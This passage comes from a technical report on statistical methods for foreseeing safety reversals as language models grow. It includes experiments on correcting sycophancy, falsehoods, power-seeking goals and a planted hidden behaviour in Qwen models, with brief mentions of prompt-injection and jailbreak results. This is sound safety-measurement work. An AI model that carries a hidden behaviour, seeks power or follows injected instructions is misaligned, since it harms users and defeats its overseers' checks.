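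Canale first applied the method to public data on Pythia-based text classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attacks that add misleading text to the input. The data covered eight model sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs at each size. Effort was the computation needed to cut the attacks' success rate to 10 percent without losing more than 2 points of accuracy. All 16 runs reached the target, and the exponent was 0.60, with a 95 percent interval from 0.42 to 0.78. Canale registered the analysis before looking at the outcomes.

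Canale added a squared term to check whether the slope changed with size. The term was positive, which would mean that effort grows faster among the larger models, but it was not significant (p = 0.06). The sixteen runs at eight sizes showed that effort grows more slowly than model size, but they were not quite enough to show that the slope changed.

The difference arises because, with evenly spaced sizes, the change in slope from the smallest model to the largest has a standard error about seven times that of the average slope. This ratio is almost the same for five sizes as for eight. In this data set, a change in the exponent would have had to be roughly 1.3 to be significant, for example from about 0 at the smallest size to 1.3 at the largest. The scatter was also large (σ = 0.59), so the effort a run needed typically differed from the line's prediction by a factor of 1.8. The amount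 of training also fell with size, from 60 rounds for the smallest model to 5 for the largest, which could create a bend in the trend or hide one.

A second study used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models at seven sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Canale gave each released model a small amount of corrective training and counted the examples needed to reduce three kinds of unwanted answers: agreeing with the user's stated opinion, repeating common falsehoods, and expressing risky goals such as seeking power. Each size had three runs, except 72 billion, which had one. A fourth test, on a planted hidden behaviour, used five sizes.

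This time there was a bend for risky goals. The exponent over the whole ladder was 0.48, and the squared term had a p-value of 0.003, which remained significant after a correction for five analyses. For false answers the p-value was 0.02, which was not significant after the correction. The slope at the top of the ladder was still poorly measured. At 72 billion parameters, the fitted exponent for risky goals was 0.99, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.33, so it is unclear whether the effort there grows more slowly or faster than the model. The bend is also not a reversal, since it concerns the effort needed to correct a model, not how safely the models behave.

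The estimate was much less precise with fewer model sizes. When Canale repeated the test for risky goals on five Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the exponent was 0.30, and its interval, widened to allow for several analyses, ran from −0.43 to 0.82. The same kind of interval for the seven Qwen2.5 sizes ran from 0.30 to 0.65. The Qwen3 result also depended on the smallest model, and removing it raised the exponent to 0.85.

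The 2,000 test items for agreement with the user came from only 55 questions, each repeated with different invented users, so the sample was effectively smaller than it looked. When Canale accounted for this by resampling the questions, the interval for that exponent widened from 0.52–1.27 to 0.30–1.49.

The trend for the same behaviour appeared to turn sharply at the largest size. The number of examples needed stayed roughly flat up to 7 billion parameters and fell at 14 and 32 billion. At 72 billion it jumped, and the single run reached the target only with the largest amount of training available. The local exponent between the last two sizes was 4.1. Canale then did two more training runs at 72 billion, and both reached the target after 128 to 256 examples, like the next smaller models. The squared term was not statistically significant even with the jump (p = 0.33), and its p-value rose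 to 0.83 after the new runs.

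## Whether a reversal can be foreseen before it appears

Every test so far needs at least one model beyond the peak. The smaller models could provide an earlier warning in two ways. The curve through their scores might show signs of a coming turn or, more promisingly, safety might already be getting worse on one group of prompts while the average is still rising.

### Fitting a curve with a break

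The usual forecasting formula is a power law, which can only rise or only fall. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a version that can turn. With one break, it is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

Here x is model size, y is an error such as the violation rate, and a is a fixed amount of error added at every size. If a is zero, the curve on logarithmic axes is two nearly straight lines joined by a bend. The error falls with slope c₀ before the bend and c₀ + c₁ after it, so in a safety reversal c₀ is positive and c₀ + c₁ is negative. The bend is at size d₁, and a larger f₁ makes it more gradual. The constant b sets the height of the curve.

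A fit with one break has six constants, and each further break adds three. Five models below the peak are too few to determine six constants, and six would leave none to check the fit.

More models below the peak would not necessarily help predict the reversal. Well below the break, x/d₁ is close to zero, so the last factor is close to 1 and the formula reduces to an ordinary power law. Scores in that range therefore contain almost no information about the other three constants. In the example ladder, the first five violation rates (30, 22, 16, 12 and 8 percent) lie close to a power law with an exponent of 0.23. Extending that power law to model 6 gives a violation rate of 6 percent, or a safety score of 94, but model 6 scored 89.

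The formula extrapolates well when the data already include the break. On 69 percent of image tasks and 75 percent of language tasks in a public benchmark of scaling curves, it gave the best forecast of the five formulas compared. Those curves plot performance against the amount of training data. Caballero and colleagues found that scores vary more between training runs when plotted against model size. Results from seven sizes of GPT-3 were enough to predict the eighth on some tasks, but many other tasks would have needed considerably more sizes.

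They also measured how far the data must extend for the fit to predict a break. They trained small models to add four-digit numbers, averaging more than 1,000 runs at each amount of training data. The error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples, but the fit predicted the rest of the curve only when it included results from at least 720 examples. Even with simulated data that had no noise, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs, the fit needed points up to 415 examples.

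This break was a speed-up rather than a reversal, but the same limit applies to any break that is sharp enough. Caballero and colleagues conclude that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the largest model in the data. Lourie and colleagues reach the same conclusion about U-shaped trends.

### Learning the shape from other curves

Another approach is to predict how a curve will continue by learning from many other curves. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 1.6 million artificial curves. Some fell smoothly, some fell at changing rates, and some fell, rose and fell again. Given the start of a new curve, the network predicts a range of possible continuations.

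They tested it on 16 real curves showing double descent, in which error falls, rises and falls again. Its forecasts were typically off by about 3 percent of the true value, compared with 5 percent for the broken power law and 9 percent for the best of the simpler formulas. Its uncertainty estimates were also more accurate than those of the other methods.

However, these forecasts mostly predict the recovery, not the first turn. Lee and colleagues never trained the network to predict the first rise from the initial fall alone, because they considered that inherently too difficult. When they gave it only the initial fall of a real double-descent curve, it failed to predict the rise.

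The method also assumes that a rising error will eventually fall. That is reasonable for double descent, but nobody has established it for safety. If a developer's violation rate had just started to rise, the method's forecast of recovery would come from the artificial curves rather than from evidence about safety.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network on real model checkpoints. The network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard S-shaped curve. An average over many tasks doesn't show whether the method can foresee a reversal.

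### When an average hides opposing trends

A developer is most likely to foresee a reversal when the overall score combines trends that go in different directions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) notes that OpenAI saw this with GPT-4, where results on single test items could change direction even though the overall trend was smooth.

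Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, used opposing trends to make a forecast for tasks on which accuracy stays flat as training compute grows and then rises suddenly. Their main example was MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, which they gave to 56 public models.

They scored each answer as −(1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives to the correct choice. They then sorted the questions by the average score of the models trained with too little compute to show the sudden rise. On the easiest questions, performance rose with compute, fell and rose again. On the hardest, it fell and then rose. At first the two trends roughly cancelled out, which kept the average flat. The average rose sharply when both were rising.

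One of the hardest questions asks which way heat "doesn't flow". The smaller models gave a probability of 0.18 to the correct answer and 0.29 to the answer that would be right without the word "doesn't".

Their forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses only the models below the sudden rise:

1. Sort the questions into easy, medium and hard groups.
2. Fit a fifth-degree polynomial to the easy group's scores and a quadratic to the hard group's, and extend both to larger amounts of compute.
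3. Average the two forecasts.
4. Convert the result to accuracy, using the relationship between score and accuracy in the smaller models.

The method predicted the coming rise on MMLU, which an S-shaped curve failed to predict. The S-shaped curve did reasonably well on an arithmetic task but missed the acceleration. Wu and Lo judge the forecasts from plots rather than a calculated error, so it is hard to tell how accurate they are.

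The forecasts also depend on choices that a developer would have to make without knowing the outcome. Wu and Lo chose the polynomials to suit the shapes they had seen, and identified the start of the sudden rise by hand. Forecasts were poor with a seventh-degree polynomial for the easy group, or a fourth- or sixth-degree one for the hard group. A fifth-degree polynomial has six coefficients, so five or six models would be too few to fit it reliably. Three tasks with steady improvement showed no opposing trends.

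The sorting may also have created part of the pattern. When a small model is close to guessing, a question can look easy because the guess happens to be right. Larger models that guess differently will then do worse on the "easy" group. A developer can avoid this by grouping the questions before testing, for instance by type of harm.

Slice-and-Sandwich has predicted rises in capability. The idea works for falls as well as rises, but nobody seems to have used it to predict a fall in safety.

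### An early warning in the example ladder

Suppose the example ladder's 2,000 prompts consist of 1,600 direct requests for harmful help and 400 requests hidden inside documents. The counts of unsafe responses below are invented, but they add up to the ladder's actual totals.

| Model | Unsafe, direct requests | Unsafe, hidden requests | Total unsafe | Safety score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 596 | 4 | 600 | 70 |
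| 2 | 432 | 8 | 440 | 78 |
| 3 | 304 | 16 | 320 | 84 |
| 4 | 208 | 32 | 240 | 88 |
| 5 | 96 | 64 | 160 | 92 |
| 6 | 92 | 128 | 220 | 89 |

Safety on hidden requests gets worse from the second model on, but average safety keeps improving until the fifth because the gains on direct requests are larger. At the last step, unsafe responses to direct requests fall by only 4 while those to hidden requests rise by 64, so average safety falls.

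A developer with results from the first five models could forecast each group separately. Unsafe responses to hidden requests have doubled at every step, so if that continues, model 6 will give 128. A power law fitted to the direct requests predicts about 74 more. The total of 202 would mean a safety score of 89.9, a fall of about 2 points, whereas the power law fitted to the average predicted a rise to 94.

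These numbers were chosen to make the method work, and noise would make the warning less clear. Between models 1 and 3, the safety score on hidden requests falls from 99 to 96. With prompt noise alone, the p-value is 0.003, or 0.03 if the developer is watching ten groups and multiplies by ten to correct for that. With run noise of 2 points, the fall is not convincing until model 5, where the score is 84 and the corrected p-value is well below 0.001. This later warning still comes before the average falls.

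Grouping prompts gives no warning if the test set lacks the kind of prompt on which safety will get worse, or if safety starts to worsen in every group at once. It might also have missed the reversal in the Prompt Injection task, where every prompt is of the same kind. Sorting the failures by type might have worked better there. If McKenzie and colleagues explain that reversal correctly, the number of responses that obeyed the injected instruction would have started to rise while the total number of failures was still falling.

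### Why small models can underestimate later growth

Canale proves a related result about the effort needed to make models safe. Suppose the total effort is a sum of power laws, one for each type of risk:

effort = a₁N^α₁ + a₂N^α₂ + …

Here N is model size and every a is positive. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the total is an average of the exponents, weighted by each risk's share of the effort. As models grow, the risks with the largest exponents take up a larger share, so the slope increases, at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the exponents. The curve therefore bends upwards unless all the exponents are equal, and a straight line fitted to small models predicts too little effort for every larger one.

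In the next invented example, the exponents are 0.5 and 1.5, and each model is again four times the size of the last.

| Model | Effort, risk 1 | Effort, risk 2 | Total | Exponent since the previous size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 2 | 200 | 8 | 208 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 400 | 64 | 464 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 800 | 512 | 1,312 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 4,096 | 5,696 | 1.06 |
| 6 | 3,200 | 32,768 | 35,968 | 1.33 |

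A line fitted to the first four models has an exponent of 0.61, so effort seems to grow more slowly than model size. It predicts an effort of about 6,600 for model 6, less than a fifth of the true figure.

The proof assumes that the efforts add up and that each follows a power law with a fixed exponent. If effort on one risk levels off or disappears in larger models, a fit to small models can overestimate later growth instead. The efforts also do not simply add up when corrections overlap, as they did in Canale's experiments, where training models to avoid false answers also lowered their rate of risky answers by 16 points on average.

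The measurements fit the prediction only partly. For the Qwen2.5 models, the exponent for correcting false answers was −0.05 over all seven sizes, 0.18 from 3 billion parameters up and 0.63 from 7 billion up. For risky goals, the exponents over the same ranges were 0.48, 0.71 and 0.59. The estimates from 7 billion up have wide intervals, and Canale did not plan these comparisons in advance.

The same mathematics can describe a reversal in safety if the violation rate is a sum of two power laws, one falling and one rising. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, report that the turns they studied always seemed to have this form. The sharpness of such a turn depends only on how much the slope changes, so the violation rate has to fall more slowly before it starts to rise. That slowing could give a developer some warning. But the turns in the paper came from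 overfitting and from training settings such as the learning rate, not from safety scores across model sizes.

This form also implies that a violation rate will keep rising once it starts to rise, whereas the network trained by Lee and colleagues would predict that it will fall again. With only one or two models past the peak, a developer's forecast would depend mostly on which assumption the developer chose.

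### Shrinking local slopes as a warning

If a reversal develops gradually, the local slopes should shrink before the safety score falls. In the example ladder, the slope halved from 13.3 to 6.6 before the score dropped. But slopes also shrink when a score is merely approaching 100, because removing the same proportion of the remaining failures adds fewer points at each step.

A developer can allow for this by tracking the proportional change in the violation rate. In the example ladder, the rate fell by 27, 27, 25 and 33 percent over the first four steps. By this measure, improvement was not slowing before the reversal. The shrinking slopes were therefore not a sign of the reversal, and their appearance before it was a coincidence.

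Even a true slowdown in the proportional change may not lead to a reversal. The score could instead level off below 100 because of a few prompts that no model handles safely, or because the judge wrongly flags some safe responses. The next table shows two invented ladders without noise. In the first, one part of the violation rate halves at each step while another grows by 15 percent. In the second, the violation rate approaches a floor of 8 percent.

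| Model | Score that will reverse | Score that levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| 3 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 5 | 90.5 | 91.1 |
| 6 | 90.2 | 91.6 |
| 7 | 89.2 | 91.8 |
| 8 | 87.8 | 91.9 |

The two ladders differ by at most 0.2 points over the first four models. At model 5, where the first ladder peaks, they differ by 0.6 points, about the size of the prompt noise in a single score. By model 8, they are 4 points apart.

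Noise makes changes in slope harder to measure than scores, because comparing two neighbouring slopes takes three scores and counts the middle one twice. From model 2 to model 4 in the example ladder, the gain per step shrinks from 6 points to 4. That 2-point change has a standard error of 2.0 points from prompt noise alone, and 5.3 points when run noise of 2 points is added.

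## Measurements that add evidence without a larger model

Extra measurements at or near the sizes already trained rely on weaker assumptions than a forecast does, and most cost far less than training a seventh model. But many of them reduce only prompt noise, which is often the smaller problem.

### Training the small models again

A developer could train each of the four smallest models in the example ladder three times instead of once. If every model is trained on the same amount of text, the eight extra runs together use 17 percent as much compute as training model 6. If the amount of text grows in proportion to model size, they use less than 1 percent as much.

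The scatter between runs of the same size then gives an estimate of run noise with eight degrees of freedom, and the 95 percent interval is 0.7 to 1.9 times the estimate. That is precise enough for most purposes. With run noise of 2 points, a comparison of models 5 and 6 has 26 percent power to detect a 3-point fall if the developer knows the noise exactly, and about 23 percent with this estimate. But the repeats don't make the scores of models 5 and 6 more precise.

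Using the estimate at the top of the ladder assumes that run noise does not change with model size, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models that differed only in their seed. Late in training, the predictions of larger models became more similar again, while those of smaller models never did, which suggests that run noise shrinks with size.

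*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how much scores varied over the last 30 checkpoints of models with about 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. On grade-school mathematics, the standard deviation fell steadily from 15.3 to 2.4 percent of the average score as model size increased, partly because the average rose. On MMLU, it was 1.0, 2.3, 0.6 and 1.2 percent, with no clear trend.

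Other results suggest that noise can be greatest in the middle of a ladder or at the top. The twelve models that Chang and colleagues tested at 300 million parameters spanned 14 points, compared with about 6 at both 150 million and 1 billion. Van der Wal and colleagues found two outlier runs, both at their largest model size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) used the same 50 runs and found that some abilities appear suddenly, at a point in training that depends on chance.

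If a run either learns a behaviour or doesn't, scores vary most between runs at model sizes where about half the runs learn it. If learning it changes the score by 12 points, the standard deviation across runs is 6 points when half learn it and 2.6 when 95 percent do.

Run noise also depends on the level of the score. Under the log-odds assumption used earlier, noise of 3 points at a score of 70 becomes about 1 point at a score of 92. A developer who still assumed 3 points of noise at 92 would miss many real falls.

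### Repeating only the safety training

Repeating only the safety training is feasible even for model 6, but it does not capture the variation between pretraining runs. The table gives the error, in points, of an average score in Chang and colleagues' study.

| Pretraining runs | 1 safety training each | 2 each | 4 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.44 | 3.11 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 2.43 | 2.20 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 1.79 | 1.69 |

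Safety-training two separately pretrained models once each gives a smaller error than safety-training one pretrained model four times. Repeating only the safety training works even less well for refusals of harmless prompts, where differences between pretraining runs accounted for more than four fifths of the noise between runs.

Repeats of this kind also require the safety data to stay fixed. When Chang and colleagues replaced their safety data with other public safety data, the average non-refusal rate on jailbreak prompts fell from 49 to 25 percent for the same data recipe. A similar change in data between two model sizes would hide any effect of size.

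### Asking every model the same prompts

Most testers already give every model the same prompts, so a paired comparison needs no extra testing. It does require testers to keep the result for each prompt, not just the totals. The table uses the earlier example, in which models 5 and 6 both fail on 120 of the prompts.

| | Model 6 safe | Model 6 unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 5 safe | 1,740 | 100 | 1,840 |
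| Model 5 unsafe | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Total | 1,780 | 220 | 2,000 |

McNemar's test uses only the 140 prompts on which the models differ. If the two models were equally safe, each of these prompts would be equally likely to favour either one. The exact version of the test calculates how often 140 fair coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 100 to 40. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, uses this version.

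A common approximation, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives, is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the two counts of disagreement. For counts of 100 and 40, the result is 59²/140, or 24.9, and the two-sided p-value is below one in a million. An unpaired test, which treats the two sets of scores as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.001. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of document images, calls the unpaired test invalid and less powerful for such data.

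McNemar's test can detect a difference only if enough prompts change outcome. Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, checked whether a technique for speeding up text generation made models less safe. Only 2 to 4 of 953 prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Even with four changes, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.125, so the test could not have found a significant difference. Kadadekar also ran an equivalence test, which can provide evidence that a difference is smaller than a chosen margin, here 3 points.

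Pairing may add little power because it does not reduce run noise. When run noise is 2 points, pairing raises the power to detect a 3-point fall from 26 to 27 percent. When run noise is 1 point, pairing raises that power from 55 to 62 percent.

### Choosing informative prompts

Many prompts reveal little because nearly every model handles them safely. Item response models, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, estimate how informative each prompt is. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied one to six safety benchmarks. The probability of a safe response is

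P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's overall safety, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The information a prompt provides about θ is a²P(1 − P). When a is 1, a prompt the model handles safely half the time provides 0.25 units, and one it handles safely 99 percent of the time provides about 0.01. The adaptive version of the method updates its estimate of θ after each response and then picks the most informative remaining prompt.

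On benchmarks where the method could closely reproduce the full ranking of models (rank correlation above 0.90), it needed at least 80 percent fewer prompts. It also separated models near the top of the scale. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 95, but their estimated θ ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

This saves testing time, which can be considerable. Heineman and colleagues used 94,000 GPU-hours to evaluate their full collection of models, compared with 23,000 to train 20 models of 1 billion parameters. But estimating a and b requires results from many other models (Spagliardi and colleagues had 29 to 82 per benchmark). Even if the method's rankings match closely, it may still miss a 3-point fall between neighbouring models.

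Two assumptions could lead a developer to miss a reversal. The statistical model describes safety with one number and requires *a* to be positive, so it fits badly if larger models get safer on direct requests and less safe on hidden ones. When choosing a fixed set of prompts to reuse, Spagliardi and colleagues also dropped those on which almost all the models behaved alike, but a larger model could be the first to fail on one of them.

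### Adding sizes near the suspected peak

A model halfway between models 5 and 6 on the logarithmic axis would have a relative size of 512. It would take half as much compute to train as model 6, or a quarter if training text grows in proportion to size. A score well above 92 would suggest that the peak lies beyond model 5, but with run noise of 2 points, one such model would not be enough to locate the peak reliably.

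Testing an extra model halfway in size between models 5 and 6 may not help show that safety falls. If the true score declines in a straight line from model 5 to model 6, the best estimate of the slope gives the halfway model no weight. The extra model helps if safety drops soon after model 5 and then levels off, because it then provides a second measurement of the lower safety level at model 6.

A new model size also needs its own training settings. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) found in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* that the best learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) fell with model size N in proportion to N^(−0.42). A model half as large therefore needs a rate about a third higher. Poor settings at one size could produce a dip or bump that looks like a change in the trend.

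### Using checkpoints from one run

Developers usually save many checkpoints during training anyway, so using them as extra evidence mostly requires more testing. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) found that including intermediate checkpoints made forecasts of a larger model's loss substantially more accurate.

Checkpoints can also indicate which tests are noisy. Heineman and colleagues trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders. Benchmark scores that varied more between the last checkpoints of a run also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting parameters and 0.86 for data order (1 would be a perfect relationship). This helps a developer choose between tests, although the two kinds of noise may differ in size.

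Averaging the last few checkpoints reduces noise. When Heineman and colleagues averaged the last five, results from small models correctly predicted which of two training datasets would be better for a large model 71.3 percent of the time, up from 68.9 percent.

Successive checkpoints are correlated, so each adds less evidence than an independent measurement would. If neighbouring checkpoints' scores have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation falls steadily as checkpoints get further apart, 20 checkpoints provide about as much evidence as three independent measurements of a single training run.

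Picking the checkpoint with the highest score adds another error. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training models by reinforcement learning, scores that looked like peaks on a 36-question test were 7 to 11 points lower on 500 questions.

The learning-rate schedule can also create a false trend. Ajroldi and colleagues kept the rate constant for most of training and lowered it over the last 20 percent. This final phase consistently reduced loss more for larger models with the same settings. Comparing checkpoints from before that phase would therefore make larger models look worse than they would be when finished. Researchers might still skip the final phases to save computation, since they accounted for about 79 percent of the project's total. Ajroldi and colleagues measured loss, and a safety score might respond differently.

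Checkpoints from pretraining also lack safety training, so the developer would have to give each one the same safety training before comparing its score with those of finished models.

### Pooling several model families

Researchers can get evidence from more training runs by testing public model families, without training new models. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations with an estimated 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on up to 10,000 dilemmas each. The dilemmas asked whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto measured the distance D between each model's preferences and those of people who had answered similar questions.

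To combine the families, Takemoto used a mixed-effects model. Leaving out the terms for release date and reasoning, it is

log D = (β₀ + u) + (β₁ + v) log S

Here S is model size, β₀ and β₁ describe the average family, and u and v are one family's departures from that average. When a family has few models, the fit pulls its line towards the average, so its estimate also relies on data from the other families. The average slope was −0.12, so larger models were closer to human preferences, and the standard deviation of slopes across families was only 0.017.

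This is good evidence of an overall trend, but it can't test for a reversal because it fits a straight line to each family. Takemoto compared four formulas for the overall trend, and none can change direction either. A developer could add a squared term, but if families peak at different sizes, a shared curve would average their peaks together. The analysis also had only five groups from which to estimate how families differ, and one of them was "Other".

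Suppose the developer could compare two model sizes in each of five families, with run noise of 2 points. If safety fell by 3 points in every family, the power to detect the average fall would be 73 percent, compared with 26 percent for one family. If the true falls still averaged 3 points but varied between families with a standard deviation of 3 points, the power would be 48 percent. Even a significant result would apply to the average family, and the developer's own family might be an exception.

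### Scores finer than pass or fail

Suppose one model would refuse a harmful request 99 percent of the time and the next larger one 80 percent. A tester who records only each model's most likely response would count both as safe. Sampling many responses or measuring each model's probability of refusing would reveal the drop.

Heineman and colleagues compared ordinary scores with bits per byte, which measures how little probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. They divided the spread of scores between models by the noise between checkpoints. Switching to bits per byte raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on grade-school mathematics and from 2.0 to 41.8 on a programming test. The switch also reduced forecasting errors on 73 percent of benchmarks, but on one reading-comprehension test the error rose from 7.6 to 27.8 percent.

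The questions in these benchmarks have known correct answers, but a model can refuse a request in many ways, so the probability of one standard refusal could fall just because a larger model words its refusals differently. Finer scores also don't remove differences between training runs. Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy and found that runs could still split into two groups.

### Spending a fixed budget on the example ladder

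If every model trains on the same amount of text, a developer with enough compute to train one more copy of model 6 could instead train four more copies of model 5, or two models halfway between models 5 and 6. The table shows the power to detect a 3-point fall from model 5 to model 6, assuming that the noise level is known and the comparison is fixed in advance. Except in the row for unlimited prompts, it also assumes that all models get the same 2,000 prompts and that extra training runs do not reduce prompt noise.

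| Use of the budget | Run noise 1 point | 2 points | 3.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 55% | 26% | 15% |
| Paired analysis (no added cost) | 62% | 27% | 15% |
| Unlimited prompts | 68% | 28% | 15% |
| One more copy of model 6 | 62% | 31% | 17% |
| Four more copies of model 5 | 67% | 35% | 19% |
| Two halfway models, score falls in a straight line | 55% | 26% | 15% |
| Two halfway models, whole fall comes before halfway | 65% | 33% | 18% |

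When run noise is 2 points or more, repeating model 5 is the best choice, even though the concern is about model 6. Four extra runs of model 5, which is cheaper to train, reduce the error in the difference between the two models more than one extra run of model 6. They also let the developer estimate run noise near the top of the ladder, where the estimate is needed. The gain is limited because model 6 still has only one run. With run noise of 2 points, even unlimited runs of model 5 would raise the power to only 39 percent.

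Adding prompts is more useful than adding copies of model 5 when run noise is low. Unlimited prompts and four more copies are equally useful when run noise is about 1 point, or about 0.7 points with a paired analysis, which has already removed much of the prompt noise.

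## From a test result to a decision to scale

After the tests, and perhaps a few extra training runs, the developer still has to decide whether to train the next model. If the tests have low power, the obvious rule of going ahead unless a test finds a significant reversal will miss most real reversals.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that safety fell by 3 points at the last step, and otherwise expects the last two sizes to be equally safe. With one model per size and run noise of 2 points, the test misses 74 percent of such falls. If there is no fall, the result is non-significant 95 percent of the time. After a non-significant result, the chance of a fall is

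0.30 × 0.74 / (0.30 × 0.74 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.25

The test has lowered it only from 30 to 25 percent. If prompt noise were the only noise, the same result would have lowered it to under 3 percent.

Kaur measures evidence by dividing the probability of a result if risk is high by its probability if risk is acceptable, so a ratio of 1 means no evidence. Here the ratio is 0.74/0.95, or 0.78. Kaur gets a ratio of 0.77 when using 520 prompts with no harmful responses to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.05 percent. Kaur compares this to early drug approvals, which treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. Failures such as thalidomide led to a requirement for trials with adequate statistical power.

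### Presuming that safety has fallen

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not much worse than the standard one. The null hypothesis is that safety has fallen by at least a stated margin, and the developer scales only if the data reject it. With a margin of 2 points, the null hypothesis for the last step is

θ₅ − θ₆ ≥ 2

The tester calculates an upper bound on the fall:

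upper bound = (score of model 5 − score of model 6) + 1.645s

As before, s is the standard deviation of the difference. Model 6 passes if the bound is below 2. Under this rule, a model whose true score has fallen by 2 points or more passes at most 5 percent of the time.

In the example ladder, the drop from 92 to 89 fails the test because 3 points already exceeds the margin. Suppose model 6 had scored 93 instead. With prompt noise only, s is 0.83 and the upper bound on the drop is −1 + 1.37 = 0.37 points, so the model passes easily. Adding run noise of 2 points raises s to 2.95 and the bound to 3.85 points, so the model fails even though its score rose.

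The table repeats this calculation for other levels of run noise. The last two columns give the chance that model 6 passes if it is truly as safe as model 5 or 1 point safer.

| Run noise (points) | Upper bound on the fall, scores of 92 and 93 | Result | Passes if equally safe | Passes if 1 point safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | Pass | 75% | 97% |
| 1 | 1.70 | Pass | 33% | 57% |
| 2 | 3.85 | Fail | 17% | 27% |
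| 3.4 | 7.03 | Fail | 11% | 15% |

The step from 92 to 93 passes only if run noise is below about 1.15 points, which is near the bottom of the plausible range.

Kadadekar provides a rare example of this kind of reasoning applied to safety scores. The tests for a difference could reliably detect only changes of at least 7.4 to 8.3 points, but the equivalence test established equivalence within a 3-point margin in 25 of 27 comparisons. In the other two, the scores were identical and at the end of the scale, where the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and the test breaks down. A developer whose models score 100 on some category of prompts would have the same problem and need a method designed for extreme proportions.

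### The objection that almost nothing would pass

A developer could fairly object that this rule would stop most ladders, including safe ones. With run noise of 2 points, model 6 would fail five times out of six even if it were as safe as model 5. For it to pass 80 percent of the time, the developer would need 14 training runs at each of the two sizes, with every run tested on its own 2,000 prompts. If the developer trains model 6 only once, even unlimited prompts and unlimited training runs of model 5 would raise the chance of passing to only 26 percent.

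The developer could widen the margin instead, but with a single run per size, the margin would have to be about 7.4 points to give an equally safe model that 80 percent chance. Model 5 responds unsafely to 8 percent of prompts, so the unsafe response rate could nearly double within this margin.

The margin therefore has to be based on an argument about harm, and a fixed number of points may be the wrong way to express it. A 2-point margin allows unsafe responses to rise by a quarter at a score of 92, from 8% to 10%, but to triple at a score of 99, from 1% to 3%.

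A developer who compares each model only with the one before it can also miss a gradual loss of safety. Five models in a row could each score 1.9 points lower than the last and still pass, although the total loss would be 9.5 points. Comparing every new model with the safest one so far prevents this. Luck probably raised that model's score a little, which makes the test slightly stricter.

Even if model 6 passes, the developer still has to extrapolate to model 7.

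### Comparing the two rules by their costs

Which rule is better depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the true score has either fallen by 3 points or risen by 1, and run noise is 2 points.

| Rule | Scales after a 3-point fall | Delays after a 1-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| Scale unless there is a significant fall | 74% | 2% |
| Scale only if model 6 passes with a 2-point margin | 2% | 73% |

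The two rules make almost exactly opposite mistakes. If q is the probability of a fall before testing, the expected cost of a rule is

q × (chance of scaling after a fall) × M + (1 − q) × (chance of delay after a rise) × D

M is the loss from missing a reversal, including the money spent on a less safe model and any harm it does. D is the loss from a needless delay, which might be missed revenue or the price of more training runs. With these error rates, the non-inferiority rule has the lower expected loss when M/D is greater than about (1 − q)/q. If q, the chance of a fall, is 20 percent, M must be more than about four times D for the rule to be the better choice.

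The next table gives expected costs when q is 20 percent and a needless delay costs 1 unit.

| Rule | Missed reversal costs 2 | Missed reversal costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always scale | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Scale unless there is a significant fall | 0.31 | 1.50 |
| Scale only if model 6 passes | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Always delay | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Threshold chosen from the costs | 0.27 | 0.58 |

Each test does only modestly better than the default it resembles. With this much noise, the choice of rule mostly determines what to do when the evidence is poor.

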